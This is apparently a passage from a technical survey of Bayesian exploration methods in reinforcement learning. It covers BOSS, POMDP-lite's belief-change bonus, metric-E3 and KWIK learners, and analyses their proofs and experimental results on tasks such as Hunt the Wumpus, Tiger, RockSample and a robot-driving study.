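
### BOSS: the best of several sampled MDPs

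*A Bayesian Sampling Approach to Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Asmuth, Li and colleagues, 2012) also uses the spread of the posterior to drive exploration, but without a bonus. Its algorithm, BOSS (Best of Sampled Set), dates from 2009. The agent draws $k$ complete MDPs from its posterior and merges them into one with the same states and $kA$ actions per state. Each of these actions combines a real action with one sampled MDP's prediction of its effects. The agent solves the merged MDP and takes the real action from the best combination. When it has tried a state-action pair $B$ times, the pair becomes known and the agent draws new samples.

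Where the posterior is wide, the samples differ and the agent can pick a very favourable one, but as the posterior narrows, the samples become nearly the same and the choice makes little difference.

The proof of optimism relies on the true MDP being drawn from the same posterior as the samples. For a given state, let $p$ be the posterior probability that an MDP values the state at least as highly as the true MDP does. If $p$ is at least $\delta_1/2$, all $k$ samples undervalue the state with probability at most $(1-\delta_1/2)^k$. If $p$ is smaller, the true MDP's value for the state must be in the top $\delta_1/2$ of the posterior, which happens with probability at most $\delta_1/2$. For $\delta_1 = 0.05$, 146 samples keep the total failure probability below 0.05. To cover every state and every round of sampling, the proof needs $\delta_1 = \delta/(S^2A)$, which requires about 72,000 samples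 in the ten-state example, whereas the experiments mostly used five or ten.

The bound on bad steps has the same form as in Theorem 1, with $SAB$ in place of $\sum C(s,a)$. The number $B$ must be large enough for the hardest pair to learn, so BOSS does not benefit in the same way if most pairs are easy. Its general bound also contains a power of $1/\delta$, and its proof requires a stronger assumption about the prior, that samples of one pair give no information about the others.

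In *Smarter Sampling in Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Castro and Precup (2010) point out that Asmuth and colleagues set $k$ and $B$ by hand in their experiments. Castro and Precup instead use the posterior variance to choose the number of samples for each pair. They divide the largest variance among the pair's transition probabilities by a tolerance and round up. With five states, their weak uniform prior and a tolerance of 0.01, a pair gets eight samples before it is tried and one after 100 visits. The agent draws new samples when the mean of a pair's posterior has moved by enough standard deviations. According to Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, this method takes less computation than BOSS and earns more reward.

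Later work reduced the number of samples further, but its guarantees are on regret instead of bad steps. *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Few Samples and Tight Guarantees* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2022) also takes the best of several samples for each pair, but the number it needs grows only logarithmically. For 10 states, 2 actions and 1,000 episodes of 20 steps, it needs about 200. As in R-max, its "prior" sends every untried pair to an absorbing state with more than the maximum reward. The regret bound holds for every MDP because this prior does not express a real belief.

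The simplest option is to draw one MDP per episode and follow its best policy, as in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013). Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this method's Bayesian regret over $N$ episodes of $H$ steps is at most of order $\sqrt{SAH^3N} + S^2AH^2$, up to logarithms. For large $N$, no algorithm can do better on the hardest priors. The result holds for every prior, no matter how the prior links the state-action pairs, so it does not need the assumptions behind Theorem 1 and BOSS. But it bounds only the average loss over the prior, not the number of bad steps in a run.

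### Results on the chain and in a maze

Sorg and colleagues first tested their bonus on the five-state chain with the three priors from the BOLT experiments. The table gives the total reward over 1,000 steps, averaged over 500 runs. The scores correspond to rewards of 10 at the end of the chain and 2 for going back, ten times as large as in the BOLT table. The optimal policy scores 3,677. BEETLE is an algorithm that plans approximately in the belief MDP.

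| Algorithm | Separate pairs | One per action | One unknown probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance bonus | 3,465 | 3,637 | 3,645 |
| $1/\sqrt{n}$ bonus | 3,462 | 3,642 | 3,645 |
| $1/n$ bonus | 3,430 | 3,642 | 3,645 |
| Mean MDP, no bonus | 3,078 | 3,257 | 3,642 |
| BOSS | 3,003 | 3,651 | 3,657 |
| BEETLE | 1,754 | 3,648 | 3,650 |

The standard errors are between 20 and 50, so the three bonuses are indistinguishable. The theory predicts this for separate state-action pairs, because the variance bonus then behaves much like a $1/\sqrt{n}$ bonus. The other two priors make the task so easy that almost every method comes close to the optimum. The comparison with BOSS and BEETLE slightly favours the bonuses, because Sorg and colleagues tuned the size of each bonus for each prior but took the other two algorithms' scores from earlier papers.

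BOSS did better where there was more structure to learn. Asmuth and colleagues tested it in a 6 × 6 maze, where an agent slips sideways one time in five and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into a pit. The outcome of a move depends only on the walls around the agent. The prior encoded that states fall into groups with the same behaviour, but not how many groups there are or which states belong to them. With $k = 10$ and $B = 10$, BOSS was close to optimal almost immediately, whereas versions of R-max took 50 to 250 trials. R-max had no information about groups, so the result mainly shows the value of a good prior. On a variant of the chain with two groups of states, ten samples gave significantly more reward than one.

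### Hunt the Wumpus

The chain experiments could not show whether the variance bonus makes better use of a structured prior than the other bonuses. Hunt the Wumpus, an old computer game, was a harder test because the agent has only one life. The agent starts in a corner of a 4 × 4 cave and can turn, move forward or shoot its only arrow. The wumpus, a monster, is in one of the other 15 squares, and each square has a pit with probability 0.2. Entering the wumpus's square or a pit kills the agent. The agent smells a stench next to the wumpus and feels a breeze next to a pit, but it cannot tell which direction either comes from.

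The arrow flies the length of the cave. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the arrow hits the wumpus, while a miss or the agent's death ends the episode with a reward of 0. Every other step gives a reward of -0.01. All agents started with the true prior and updated their beliefs correctly. Sorg and colleagues tuned the size of each bonus and the number of samples BOSS draws, and averaged the reward over 500 episodes, each in a new cave.

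| Algorithm | Best setting | Reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Variance bonus | 0.24 | 0.508 |
| $1/n$ bonus | 0.012 | 0.293 |
| $1/\sqrt{n}$ bonus | 0.012 | 0.291 |
| Mean MDP, no bonus | – | 0.266 |
| BOSS | 20 samples | 0.183 |

BOSS immediately turned and shot. The wumpus was in the line of fire in some of its sampled caves, and the merged MDP let the agent choose one of those. A shot along one side of the cave passes through three of the 15 possible squares, so it hits one time in five, which is consistent with BOSS's score of 0.183. Merging treats the agent's uncertainty as something the agent can control. This does little harm when a wrong guess only wastes time, but here the agent had only one arrow. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) describes BOSS and its variants as generally robust but prone to exploring too much.

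The agent without a bonus walked straight ahead until it felt a breeze and then usually shot in the direction it had explored least. The agents with count-based bonuses did almost the same, because their best setting was barely larger than the penalty for a step. With larger bonuses, they spent most of their time on safe actions such as turning in circles. A count-based bonus rewards any action the agent has rarely tried in a given state, even if the agent already knows the result. The variance bonus is zero for such actions, so its setting could be twenty times larger without this side effect. It also worked well over a wide range of settings.

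The variance agent was not optimal either, as it sometimes kept looking for pits after it had found the wumpus. The bonus is also highest where the agent is least sure whether it will survive. If death and survival are the only outcomes counted, a setting of 0.24 gives a bonus of about 0.14 for entering a square with a 20 per cent chance of a pit, and about 0.17 for one with a 56 per cent chance. Deaths and missed shots both score 0, so the averages do not show how many agents died exploring.

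The small bonus limited this attraction, but its size came from tuning rather than from the theorem. Even in the ten-state example, the theorem's multiplier for the transition term is about 24,000, and a reward of 1 for killing the wumpus would hardly matter next to bonuses of that size. The theorem also doesn't treat a fatal step as especially bad, since a dead agent cannot take any more bad steps.

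## POMDP-lite: the known state-action MDP built on a belief

In Hunt the Wumpus, the agent is uncertain only about the layout, such as where the pits are, and the layout stays fixed for the whole game. In many robot tasks the unknown is also fixed, such as the mass of the robot's arm, the dish a cook is preparing, or whether another driver will give way. Chen, Frazzoli and colleagues (2016), in *POMDP-lite for Robust Robot Planning under Uncertainty*, called such problems POMDP-lite and designed an exploration bonus for them. As with the variance bonus of Sorg and colleagues, the prior can link state-action pairs in any way, but here it covers a finite number of possibilities. Their analysis compares the agent with the Bayes-optimal policy instead of the best policy for the true MDP, so they needed a known state-action MDP built from the agent's belief.

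### A set of MDPs in place of a POMDP

In a POMDP, the agent does not see the full state. After each action it receives an observation, whose probabilities depend on the action and the new state, and uses it to update a belief over states. The hidden state can change at random, so an agent that has worked it out can become uncertain about it again.

A POMDP-lite divides the state into a visible part $x$ and a hidden part $\theta$, which can take finitely many values. The hidden part either stays constant or changes deterministically, so once an agent works it out, the agent will always know it.

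In the Tiger problem, a standard POMDP example, an agent faces two closed doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the other gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and a report of which door the tiger is behind that is correct 85 per cent of the time. In the original version, the game restarts after the agent opens a door, with the tiger placed behind a random door. A POMDP-lite does not allow this random change, so Chen and colleagues end the game when the agent opens a door.

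They prove that a POMDP-lite is equivalent to a set of MDPs, one for each value of $\theta$. To construct these MDPs, they count the last observation $o$ as part of the visible state. With $s = (x,o)$, the transition probabilities for a fixed $\theta$ are

$$T_\theta(s'|s,a) = P(x'|\theta,x,a)\,P(o'|\theta,x',a).$$

Observation noise becomes part of the transitions. If the tiger is on the left, listening takes the agent to the state "heard left" with probability 0.85 and to "heard right" with probability 0.15. If the tiger is on the right, the two probabilities swap. Tiger is therefore a pair of MDPs with four states each: the start, the two reports and the end. The agent always sees its state but does not know which MDP it is in.

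If the hidden variable changes deterministically, Chen and colleagues index the MDPs by its initial value and add the agent's whole history to the visible state. The history and the initial value together determine the current value. However, the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time, so a bound polynomial in the number of states is of little use. A short summary of the history is sometimes enough. If the tiger changed sides after every listen, for example, the agent would only have to remember whether it had listened an even or odd number of times.

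Exact planning remains hard even when the hidden variable is fixed. Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues (2012), in *MOMDPs*, studied the same kind of model for wildlife management, where four experts each made a different prediction of how a population of Gouldian finches would respond to protection measures. They proved that finite-horizon planning is PSPACE-complete even if the true MDP is a fixed member of a known finite set, so in the worst case it is as hard as for general POMDPs. *Fast tracking stationary MOMDPs for adaptive management problems* (2017) reports that solvers converge very slowly on all but trivial problems of this kind.

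The restriction does help with another objective, maximising the probability of eventually reaching a target. No algorithm can approximate this maximum probability for all POMDPs, even to within a third. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute it to any accuracy when the current state, action and observation together determine the next state. One-shot Tiger satisfies this condition, as does any POMDP-lite whose observations include $x$.

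### A bonus for changes in belief

The agent plans in the mean MDP and adds a bonus for each state-action pair:

$$RB(b,s,a) = \beta\sum_{s'}P_b(s'|s,a)\,\lVert b_{s'}-b\rVert_1.$$

Here $b_{s'}$ is the belief after the agent sees $s'$, and the L1 distance $\lVert b_{s'}-b\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all values of $\theta$. The bonus is thus $\beta$ times the expected change in belief. The agent keeps the belief fixed while planning, takes one action, updates the belief and plans again. For large problems, Chen and colleagues plan with UCT, a method that samples possible futures from the current state.

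Like the variance bonus, this bonus is zero for pure noise, because an observation that is equally likely in every candidate MDP leaves the belief unchanged. This prevents a well-known failure of exploration bonuses, which *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) illustrates with agents that fixate on a noisy television screen. But the agent would still get a bonus for learning something useless, such as the tiger's colour, if the hidden variable included it.

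With two candidate MDPs, the first of which has probability $p$, the formula becomes

$$RB(b,s,a) = 2\beta\,p(1-p)\sum_{s'}\left|T_1(s'|s,a)-T_2(s'|s,a)\right|.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the agent's belief about which MDP it is in. Sorg and colleagues' bonus contains the square root of a variance, so it shrinks more slowly than this factor as the agent becomes certain, just as MBIE-EB's bonus shrinks more slowly than BEB's.

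Other researchers use information gain to measure what the agent learns. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier work in which even simple visit counts measure the information gain of an agent that models its observations.

### Mean dynamics on the known set

For their proof, Chen and colleagues count a pair as known when its bonus is below $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$. Their known state-action MDP, $M_K$, has the following rewards and transitions:

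- A pair in $K$ has the mean reward $R_b(s,a)$ and the mean transition probabilities $P_b(s'|s,a)$, without the bonus.
- A pair outside $K$ gives a single reward equal to the agent's current estimate $\tilde{Q}(b,s,a)$ and leads to an absorbing state with reward 0.

POMDP-lite takes its treatment of unknown pairs from the 2006 version by Strehl and colleagues. Its use of the mean dynamics on $K$ is new; they, and later Sorg and colleagues, used the true dynamics.

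In those versions, the agent has an accurate model of every known pair. Here, a pair is known if trying it would hardly change the agent's belief, which may be because there is nothing left to learn or because the pair was never informative. If listening in Tiger were right only half the time, it would have a bonus of zero. Opening a door would too, because it gives no observation and ends the game. Every pair would then be known from the start, although the agent would have no idea where the tiger is.

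With $\gamma = 0.95$, opening a door at random is worth $-45$ on average and listening forever is worth $-20$, so the Bayes-optimal agent never opens a door. The best policy for the true MDP opens the safe door at once and receives 10. No amount of experience would bring the agent close to that policy, so a proof based on this $M_K$ cannot use it as the comparator.

As long as the belief stays the same, the mean MDP correctly predicts a policy's average reward across the candidate MDPs. Visiting known state-action pairs hardly changes the belief, so the prediction is accurate for any policy that stays in $K$. The Bayes-optimal policy is a suitable comparator because its value is also an average over the belief.

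### Optimism, accuracy and the bound

Chen and colleagues first prove optimism, meaning that the agent's value estimate is at least the Bayes-optimal value minus $\varepsilon$. As in the proof for BEB, the bonus has to cover what the Bayes-optimal agent can gain by learning. If that agent's belief moves from $b_0$ to $b_i$, the mean reward of a state-action pair changes by at most $\lVert b_i-b_0\rVert_1$, and the changes in transition probabilities are bounded similarly. This distance is at most the sum of the belief changes at each step. Since the bonus is $\beta$ times the expected belief change, a large enough $\beta$ covers the whole gain.

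With rewards between 0 and 1, they need a $\beta$ of order

$$\frac{S^2A}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For 10 states, 2 actions and $\gamma = 0.95$, this makes $\beta$ 80,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The factor $S^2A$ comes from summing the changes over all state-action pairs and next states in the proof. It looks avoidable, because the planner uses only one pair at a time, and neither the mean reward nor the next-state distribution of a single pair can change by more than $\lVert b_i-b_0\rVert_1$ in total. Without this factor, $\beta$ would be about 400. For an independent Dirichlet prior, Chen and colleagues measure the change in belief by the change in the mean transition probabilities, which is at most $2/(1+\alpha_0)$ for a pair with a total count of $\alpha_0$. With $\beta = 400$, the bonus would then be at most $800/(1+\alpha_0)$, which equals BEB's bonus for the same horizon.

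Accuracy is easier to prove than for R-max, because the agent calculates the mean MDP exactly from its belief, without sampling error. On $K$, the MDP the agent plans in differs from $M_K$ only by the bonuses. Each bonus is below $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$, so their discounted sum is below $\varepsilon$. Outside $K$, each state-action pair has the same value in both MDPs.

The rest of the proof follows the general theorem of Strehl and colleagues. Bonuses can raise the agent's estimates to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 400 in the example, so an escape can cost more than it does for R-max. The result is Theorem 2. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent is within $4\varepsilon$ of the Bayes-optimal policy on all but

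$$O\left(\frac{\sum_{s,a}\zeta(s,a)}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^3}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}\right)$$

steps, where $\zeta(s,a)$ is the number of visits after which the pair's bonus stays below the threshold. The theorem assumes that the agent stops updating its belief on known pairs, although the algorithm Chen and colleagues list updates it after every step.

Chen and colleagues work out $\zeta$ for two kinds of prior. If all candidate MDPs are deterministic, one visit to a state-action pair reveals its outcome, so $\zeta$ is at most 1. With $\varepsilon = 2$, the bound in the ten-state example is then 80,000 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. For the independent Dirichlet prior, $\zeta$ is about 800,000 visits and the bound is 64 billion steps, compared with 16,000 visits and 320 million steps for BEB. They give no value of $\zeta$ for a finite set of noisy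 MDPs, although they designed the algorithm mainly for finite priors and most of their test problems have noisy observations.

### A bonus that goes back up

Theorem 2 also assumes that a pair's bonus never increases as the agent learns. Chen and colleagues' intuition is that an agent learns more from a pair by trying it earlier. For Tiger, which they do not check, the two MDPs differ by 0.7 in the probability of each report, so the bonus for listening is $2.8\,\beta\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the tiger is on the left.

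| Reports so far | Probability of left | Bonus for listening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | $0.70\beta$ |
| Left | 0.85 | $0.36\beta$ |
| Left, left | 0.97 | $0.08\beta$ |
| Left, right | 0.50 | $0.70\beta$ |

Two contradictory reports cancel out, and the bonus returns to its initial value. The second report contradicts the first about one time in four, so the assumption fails on a history that occurs often.

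The optimism proof relies on the assumption when it compares future changes in belief with the bonuses at the current belief. Suppose the agent has heard one report of "left" and plans two more listens. Its plan includes a bonus of $0.357\beta$ for each, or about $0.71\beta$ in total. If the next report is "right", the belief changes by 0.70, and the report after that changes it by another 0.70. The total change is 1.40, about twice the 0.71 counted in the bonuses.

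Theorem 2 therefore does not apply to Tiger, the paper's introductory example, or to other tasks with noisy sensors. Its conclusion may still be true for them, because the bonus in Tiger decreases on average. Across all possible reports, the two extra listens change the belief by an average of 0.36 and 0.24, which the bonuses do cover. More generally, Fijalkow and colleagues cite a proof by Chatterjee and colleagues that the entropy of a belief over fixed environments never increases on average. A proof based on averages might therefore work without the assumption, but it would have to account for agents that listen again mainly after contradictory reports, when the bonus is high.

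The definition of $\zeta$ needs a similar correction. A limit on the number of visits can hold only with high probability, because no number of listens guarantees a small bonus. After ten listens, the reports are evenly split 0.8 per cent of the time, and the bonus is back at $0.70\beta$.

Chen and colleagues present the independent Dirichlet prior as a case that satisfies the assumption, but the bonus can increase in this case too. By the formula in their proof, a pair with counts of 9 and 1 for two next states has a bonus of $0.033\beta$. If the rarer transition happens again, the counts become 9 and 2 and the bonus rises to $0.050\beta$. Only the upper bound $2\beta/(1+\alpha_0)$ falls with every visit. An agent that used this bound as its bonus would satisfy the assumption, but it would essentially be running BEB.

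The assumption does hold if the candidate MDPs are deterministic and the prior treats all pairs as unrelated. Each pair's bonus then stays the same until the agent tries the pair, then drops to zero. With a correlated prior, the assumption can fail even in a deterministic environment. In the cave from the previous section, feeling a breeze raises the probability of a pit in a neighbouring square from 0.2 to 0.56, which raises the bonus for finding out whether that square has a pit from $0.64\beta$ to $0.99\beta$.

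### How large should β be?

Tiger is also simple enough to show how the agent's behaviour depends on $\beta$. Let $\gamma = 0.95$, and let $q$ be the probability that the likelier door is safe. Opening that door is worth $110q - 100$. Because the agent plans with a fixed belief, it ignores how listening could improve its choice of door, so its only alternative to opening now is to listen forever. Listening forever is worth $20(RB - 1)$, and the agent opens a door as soon as opening is worth more. The table shows how many more reports one side must have than the other before the agent opens a door, and the agent's expected total reward from the start.

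| $\beta$ | Required lead | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.9 | 1 report | −7.2 |
| 1.9 to 16 | 2 reports | 3.3 |
| 16 to 97 | 3 reports | 3.8 |
| 2.1 million | 9 reports | −4.2 |

The Bayes-optimal agent waits for a lead of three reports, and any $\beta$ between 16 and 97 gives the same behaviour. Without a bonus, the agent opens a door after one report and meets the tiger 15 per cent of the time. The last row uses the theorem's value, $S^2A/(1-\gamma)^2 = 19{,}200$, multiplied by 110 because Tiger's rewards range from −100 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1.

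Even a $\beta$ more than 20,000 times too large only triples the required lead. Once the agent is fairly sure, each report added to the lead divides the bonus by nearly six. A count-based bonus would need about six times as many visits to shrink by the same factor. But the extra listening loses enough reward to make the agent's total negative.

A near Bayes-optimal agent can still explore when the Bayes-optimal agent would not. In the two-button example, suppose the right button is good with probability 0.1 and the agent observes each payout. The bonus for pressing the right button is $0.36\beta$, and the agent tries it once if $\beta$ is above about 1.4. That press counts as a single bad step, which the theorem allows.

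### RockSample, Battleship and a cup

Chen and colleagues tuned $\beta$ for their experiments before the agent started planning. They note that it was typically much smaller than Theorem 2 requires, which is common for algorithms of this kind. Araya-López and colleagues' objection to such tuning is weaker here because the designer has a model of every candidate MDP and can test values of $\beta$ in simulation. The objection still applies if the true environment is not among the candidates.

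The other algorithms in the comparison plan directly in the POMDP. POMCP runs a Monte Carlo tree search, and DESPOT searches a fixed sample of possible futures. SARSOP computes a policy in advance, and its score roughly indicates the best achievable on moderately sized problems. All except SARSOP had one second to plan each step.

In RockSample, a robot crosses a grid of rocks that are each good or bad with equal probability. Sampling a good rock gives a reward of 10 and sampling a bad one gives −10. The robot can examine a rock from a distance, but its sensor is less accurate for rocks that are further away. In Battleship, the agent fires at one cell of a grid at a time until it has sunk a hidden fleet. Each shot gives a reward of −1, and sinking the last ship of an $n \times n$ game gives $n^2$. The largest game has about $10^{20}$ states. The table gives average total rewards over 1,000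 runs, except for SARSOP, whose scores come from an earlier paper.

| Problem | POMDP-lite | DESPOT | POMCP | Mean MDP | SARSOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RockSample, 7 × 7, 8 rocks | 21.03 | 20.80 | 19.95 | 15.11 | 21.47 |
| RockSample, 11 × 11, 11 rocks | 21.52 | 21.12 | 20.11 | 11.64 | 21.56 |
| RockSample, 15 × 15, 15 rocks | 18.63 | 18.59 | 15.51 | 7.53 | – |
| RockSample, 20 × 20, 20 rocks | 16.81 | 12.56 | 12.11 | 6.96 | – |
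| Battleship, 10 × 10, 5 ships | 58.16 | 56.34 | 57.40 | 57.46 | – |
| Battleship, 15 × 15, 7 ships | 127.12 | 117.39 | 119.33 | 122.60 | – |

On the two smallest RockSample maps, POMDP-lite scored within about 2 per cent of SARSOP, but SARSOP could not handle the larger maps. POMDP-lite tied with DESPOT on the 15 × 15 map and scored 34 per cent more than DESPOT on the largest.

The bonus made a much bigger difference in RockSample than in Battleship. In the mean MDP, an unexamined rock is worth nothing on average, and examining it appears useless because the plan holds the belief fixed. An agent without a bonus therefore has no reason to use its sensor. In Battleship, every shot that might hit a ship also gives information, so an agent without a bonus explores anyway. On the larger grid, that agent needed about 102 shots, compared with 98 for POMDP-lite and 106 for POMCP. Theorem 2 does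 not apply to Battleship because the game has no discounting.

The third task was to grasp a cup on a shelf. The robot knew its own position exactly but could locate the cup only by touching it with its fingers. When Chen and colleagues tested the policies on the planning model, POMDP-lite scored 15.56, POMCP 14.17, the mean-MDP agent 14.16 and DESPOT 11.35. They then ran 100 trials in a physics simulator, where POMDP-lite scored 15.46 and succeeded in 98 trials, while POMCP scored 12.91 and succeeded in 94. The reported margins of error were 1.20 and 2.10, respectively, so the simulator results do not clearly show which is better.

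*Bayes-CPACE* reports a later, less favourable test on Tiger, in which POMDP-lite scored 11.8 with tuned parameters, QMDP 16.5 and SARSOP 17.8. QMDP averages the optimal Q-values of the candidate MDPs and never explores deliberately. Since the maximum score in the one-shot game is 10, the agents must have been able to open several doors. If the tiger moved at random between openings, the task was not a POMDP-lite. In a variant where the agent must first walk to a wall to locate the tiger, SARSOP scored 29.0, POMDP-lite 15.1 and QMDP 0.

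General POMDP planners have also improved since 2016. *BetaZero* (2023) plans over beliefs using approximations learned in advance. *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (2025) describes a planner that clearly beat POMCP and a parallel version of DESPOT on a 20 × 20 RockSample map with several robots and 625 joint actions. The lead that Chen and colleagues found on large problems may therefore no longer hold.

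### Testing other drivers

Three of the researchers later used the bonus in *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Hsu and Lee, 2018), where a robot car has to find out whether a human driver is aggressive or conservative. The hidden variable is the driver's intention, which stays fixed during an encounter. Waiting reveals little, because the human keeps driving at the same speed. But if the robot car starts to change lanes, a conservative driver slows down and an aggressive one may accelerate.

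The researchers learned a model of human behaviour from 160 simulated drives by ten participants, then compared robots with and without the bonus, with 200 runs for each scenario. They counted a near-miss when the cars would have collided within one second at their current speeds. When the cars were far apart or slow, the robot with the bonus reached its goal faster, and near-misses occurred in fewer than 2 per cent of runs. When the cars started close together and moving fast, the same robot caused many near-misses. In the intersection scenario, their rate exceeded 0.35, the figure the researchers used for ordinary traffic.

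To prevent this, they multiplied the bonus by an estimate of how safe each action is, based on how often a careful human expert had taken it in the same situation. The guided robot caused far fewer near-misses. When exploration was safe, it still reached its goal faster than a robot without a bonus.

Chen, Hsu and Lee also prove that the guided agent is near Bayes-optimal, but their proof divides the required $\beta$ by the lowest safety estimate of any pair. An action the expert never demonstrated has an estimate of about 0.01, so $\beta$ becomes about 100 times larger. The guidance then no longer lowers any action's bonus below its original value, and safer actions get up to 100 times their original bonus. The experiments used a $\beta$ tuned for the unguided robot, so the theorem does not cover the robot that drove safely. The proof also relies on the optimism lemma from 2016, including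 the assumption that bonuses never increase.

### Without a prior, or without the candidate MDPs

POMDP-lite requires a prior over the candidate MDPs. Brice and Chatterjee warn that optimising the average under an arbitrary prior can hide poor performance in one of the candidates, so they judge a policy by the candidate in which it does worst. In the two-button example with $\gamma = 0.9$, trying the right button once gives a total of 5.4 in the worst case, while never trying it gives 6, so an agent that plans for the worst case never tries the right button, however likely that button is to be good.

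The best worst-case policy may need to randomize its actions. Brice and Chatterjee proved that, for $n$ environments, randomizing among at most $n$ deterministic policies is enough. In *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) found that the complexity of finite-horizon planning drops from PSPACE-complete to NP-complete if all transitions and observations are deterministic. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) also optimizes policies for the worst case. It limits them to finite memory because optimal POMDP policies can require infinite memory and are in general impossible to compute.

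Designers who have a prior can also train a policy in advance instead of using the bonus. *Bayesian Policy Optimization for Model Uncertainty* (2018) describes an agent that trains on MDPs drawn from the prior and learns to choose actions based on both its state and its belief.

All of these methods assume that the designer knows the candidate MDPs. The problem is much harder if the agent also has to learn them and each episode uses one picked at random. *RL for Latent MDPs* (2021) gives a lower bound on the number of episodes that is exponential in the number of candidates, $M$. *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (2024) states this bound as $(SA)^M$ and aims to match it up to polynomial factors. With 10 states and 2 actions, $(SA)^M$ is 160,000 for 4 candidates and about 10 trillion for 10.

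## Continuous state and belief spaces: metric-E3, C-PACE and Bayes-CPACE

A robot arm that measures its joint angles precisely is almost never in exactly the same state twice. In a continuous space, the probability of visiting a state twice can be zero, as *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, and visit counts then become meaningless. An R-max agent would keep treating every state it enters as new. Beliefs cause the same problem. A belief is a list of probabilities, so a belief MDP can have infinitely many states even if the physical environment has only two.

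In a continuous space, the agent can use data from nearby states. This requires a measure of distance under which nearby state-action pairs behave alike. The agent counts a pair as known once it has enough samples from nearby pairs. The guarantee then depends on the number of neighbourhoods needed to cover the space rather than the number of states.

### Metric-E3

Kakade, Kearns and Langford (2003), in *Exploration in Metric State Spaces*, adapted E3 in this way. Their algorithm, metric-E3, takes a distance between state-action pairs as an input and relies on two assumptions:

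- Local modelling: from $m$ samples within distance $\alpha$ of a pair, the agent can build a model of that pair. The model's next-state probabilities have a total error of at most $\alpha$, and so does its reward. Only the starting points of the samples have to be close together, and the next states can be anywhere.
- Approximate planning: given a model that can generate transitions, a planner finds a policy whose average reward over $T$ steps is within $\beta$ of the best.

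A pair is known if the agent has at least $m$ samples within $\alpha$ of it. The agent can't list all known pairs because there may be infinitely many, but it can check any pair against its records. As in E3, it computes an exploration plan and an exploitation plan. If the exploration plan has value above $\varepsilon$, the agent explores. Otherwise, it halts and outputs the exploitation policy.

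The agent can take at most $mN(\alpha)$ unknown pairs before everything is known, where the covering number $N(\alpha)$ is the size of the largest set of pairs in which no two are within $\alpha$ of each other. (The paper formally defines it as the size of the largest cover with no redundant member, which can give a larger number, but the proof needs only the definition used here.) If $m = 1$, each unknown pair is more than $\alpha$ away from every earlier one, so the unknown pairs form such a set and there are at most $N(\alpha)$ of them. For larger $m$, we can sort the unknown pairs into $m$ such sets by adding each new pair to a set that has no member within $\alpha$ of it. A suitable set always exists, because a pair with a close neighbour in all $m$ sets would have $m$ close samples and would already be known.

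For a unit square, let the distance between two points be the larger of their horizontal and vertical differences. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the square divides into 100 cells with sides of 0.1. Two points in the same cell are at most 0.1 apart, so a set of points that are all more than 0.1 apart has at most one point per cell. A 10 × 10 grid spread over the whole square is such a set, so $N(0.1) = 100$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the covering number is 10,000. A $d$-dimensional unit cube has a covering number of about $(1/\alpha)^d$, or a million for six dimensions and $\alpha = 0.1$. If the agent has two actions and data about one gives no information about the other, all these numbers double.

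Many authors instead define the covering number as the smallest number of neighbourhoods that cover the space, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) does. By that definition the square needs only 25 neighbourhoods at $\alpha = 0.1$, but the number grows at the same rate under both definitions as $\alpha$ shrinks.

The covering number can also be small in a large space. Kakade and colleagues describe a robot in a maze that can predict the effects of its actions anywhere it can see. They set the distance between two points to zero if there is a line of sight between them and to infinity otherwise. An L-shaped corridor then has a covering number of 2, however long its arms are, because there is a line of sight between any two points in the same arm. This distance violates the triangle inequality, which the proof doesn't use.

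With probability at least $1-\delta$, metric-E3 halts after at most

$$\frac{T\,m\,N(\alpha)}{\varepsilon-\alpha(T+1)}\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + m\,N(\alpha)$$

actions. Its policy then has an average reward over $T$ steps within $\varepsilon + 2\beta + 2\alpha(T+1)$ of the best from the current state. To get this result, Kakade and colleagues had to prove a Simulation Lemma that does not depend on the number of states. In their version the model error is at most $\alpha(T+1)$ for average rewards.

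The neighbourhoods must be small because $\alpha(T+1)$ has to stay below $\varepsilon$. For $T = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\alpha$ could be 0.0025. The unit square with two actions then has a covering number of 320,000. Even if one sample per neighbourhood is enough, the bound is about 400 million actions for $\delta = 0.05$. The policy may still fall short of the best average reward by 0.2.

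If we divide the square into cells to run the original E3 on them, the cells may not form an MDP, as Kakade and colleagues explain. Near a corner where three cells meet, the same action can lead to different cells depending on exactly where the agent is, so the next cell does not depend on the current cell and action alone. Metric-E3 avoids this by keeping the exact states, but planning remains as hard as in the original space. One planner that meets the assumption takes time exponential in $T$ but independent of the number of states.

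### Learners that can answer "I don't know"

Both metric-E3 and R-max need a learner that predicts accurately for some inputs and recognises which inputs those are. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, made this a general requirement, called KWIK. The learner receives one input at a time and either predicts the output or answers "I don't know", in which case it observes the output, possibly with noise. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every prediction must be accurate to within $\varepsilon$. The number of "I don't know" answers must stay below a bound $B(\varepsilon,\delta)$.

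The bound must hold even if an adversary chooses the inputs, because an exploring agent chooses its own inputs and its choices change as it learns. Most learning theory instead assumes that inputs come from a fixed distribution.

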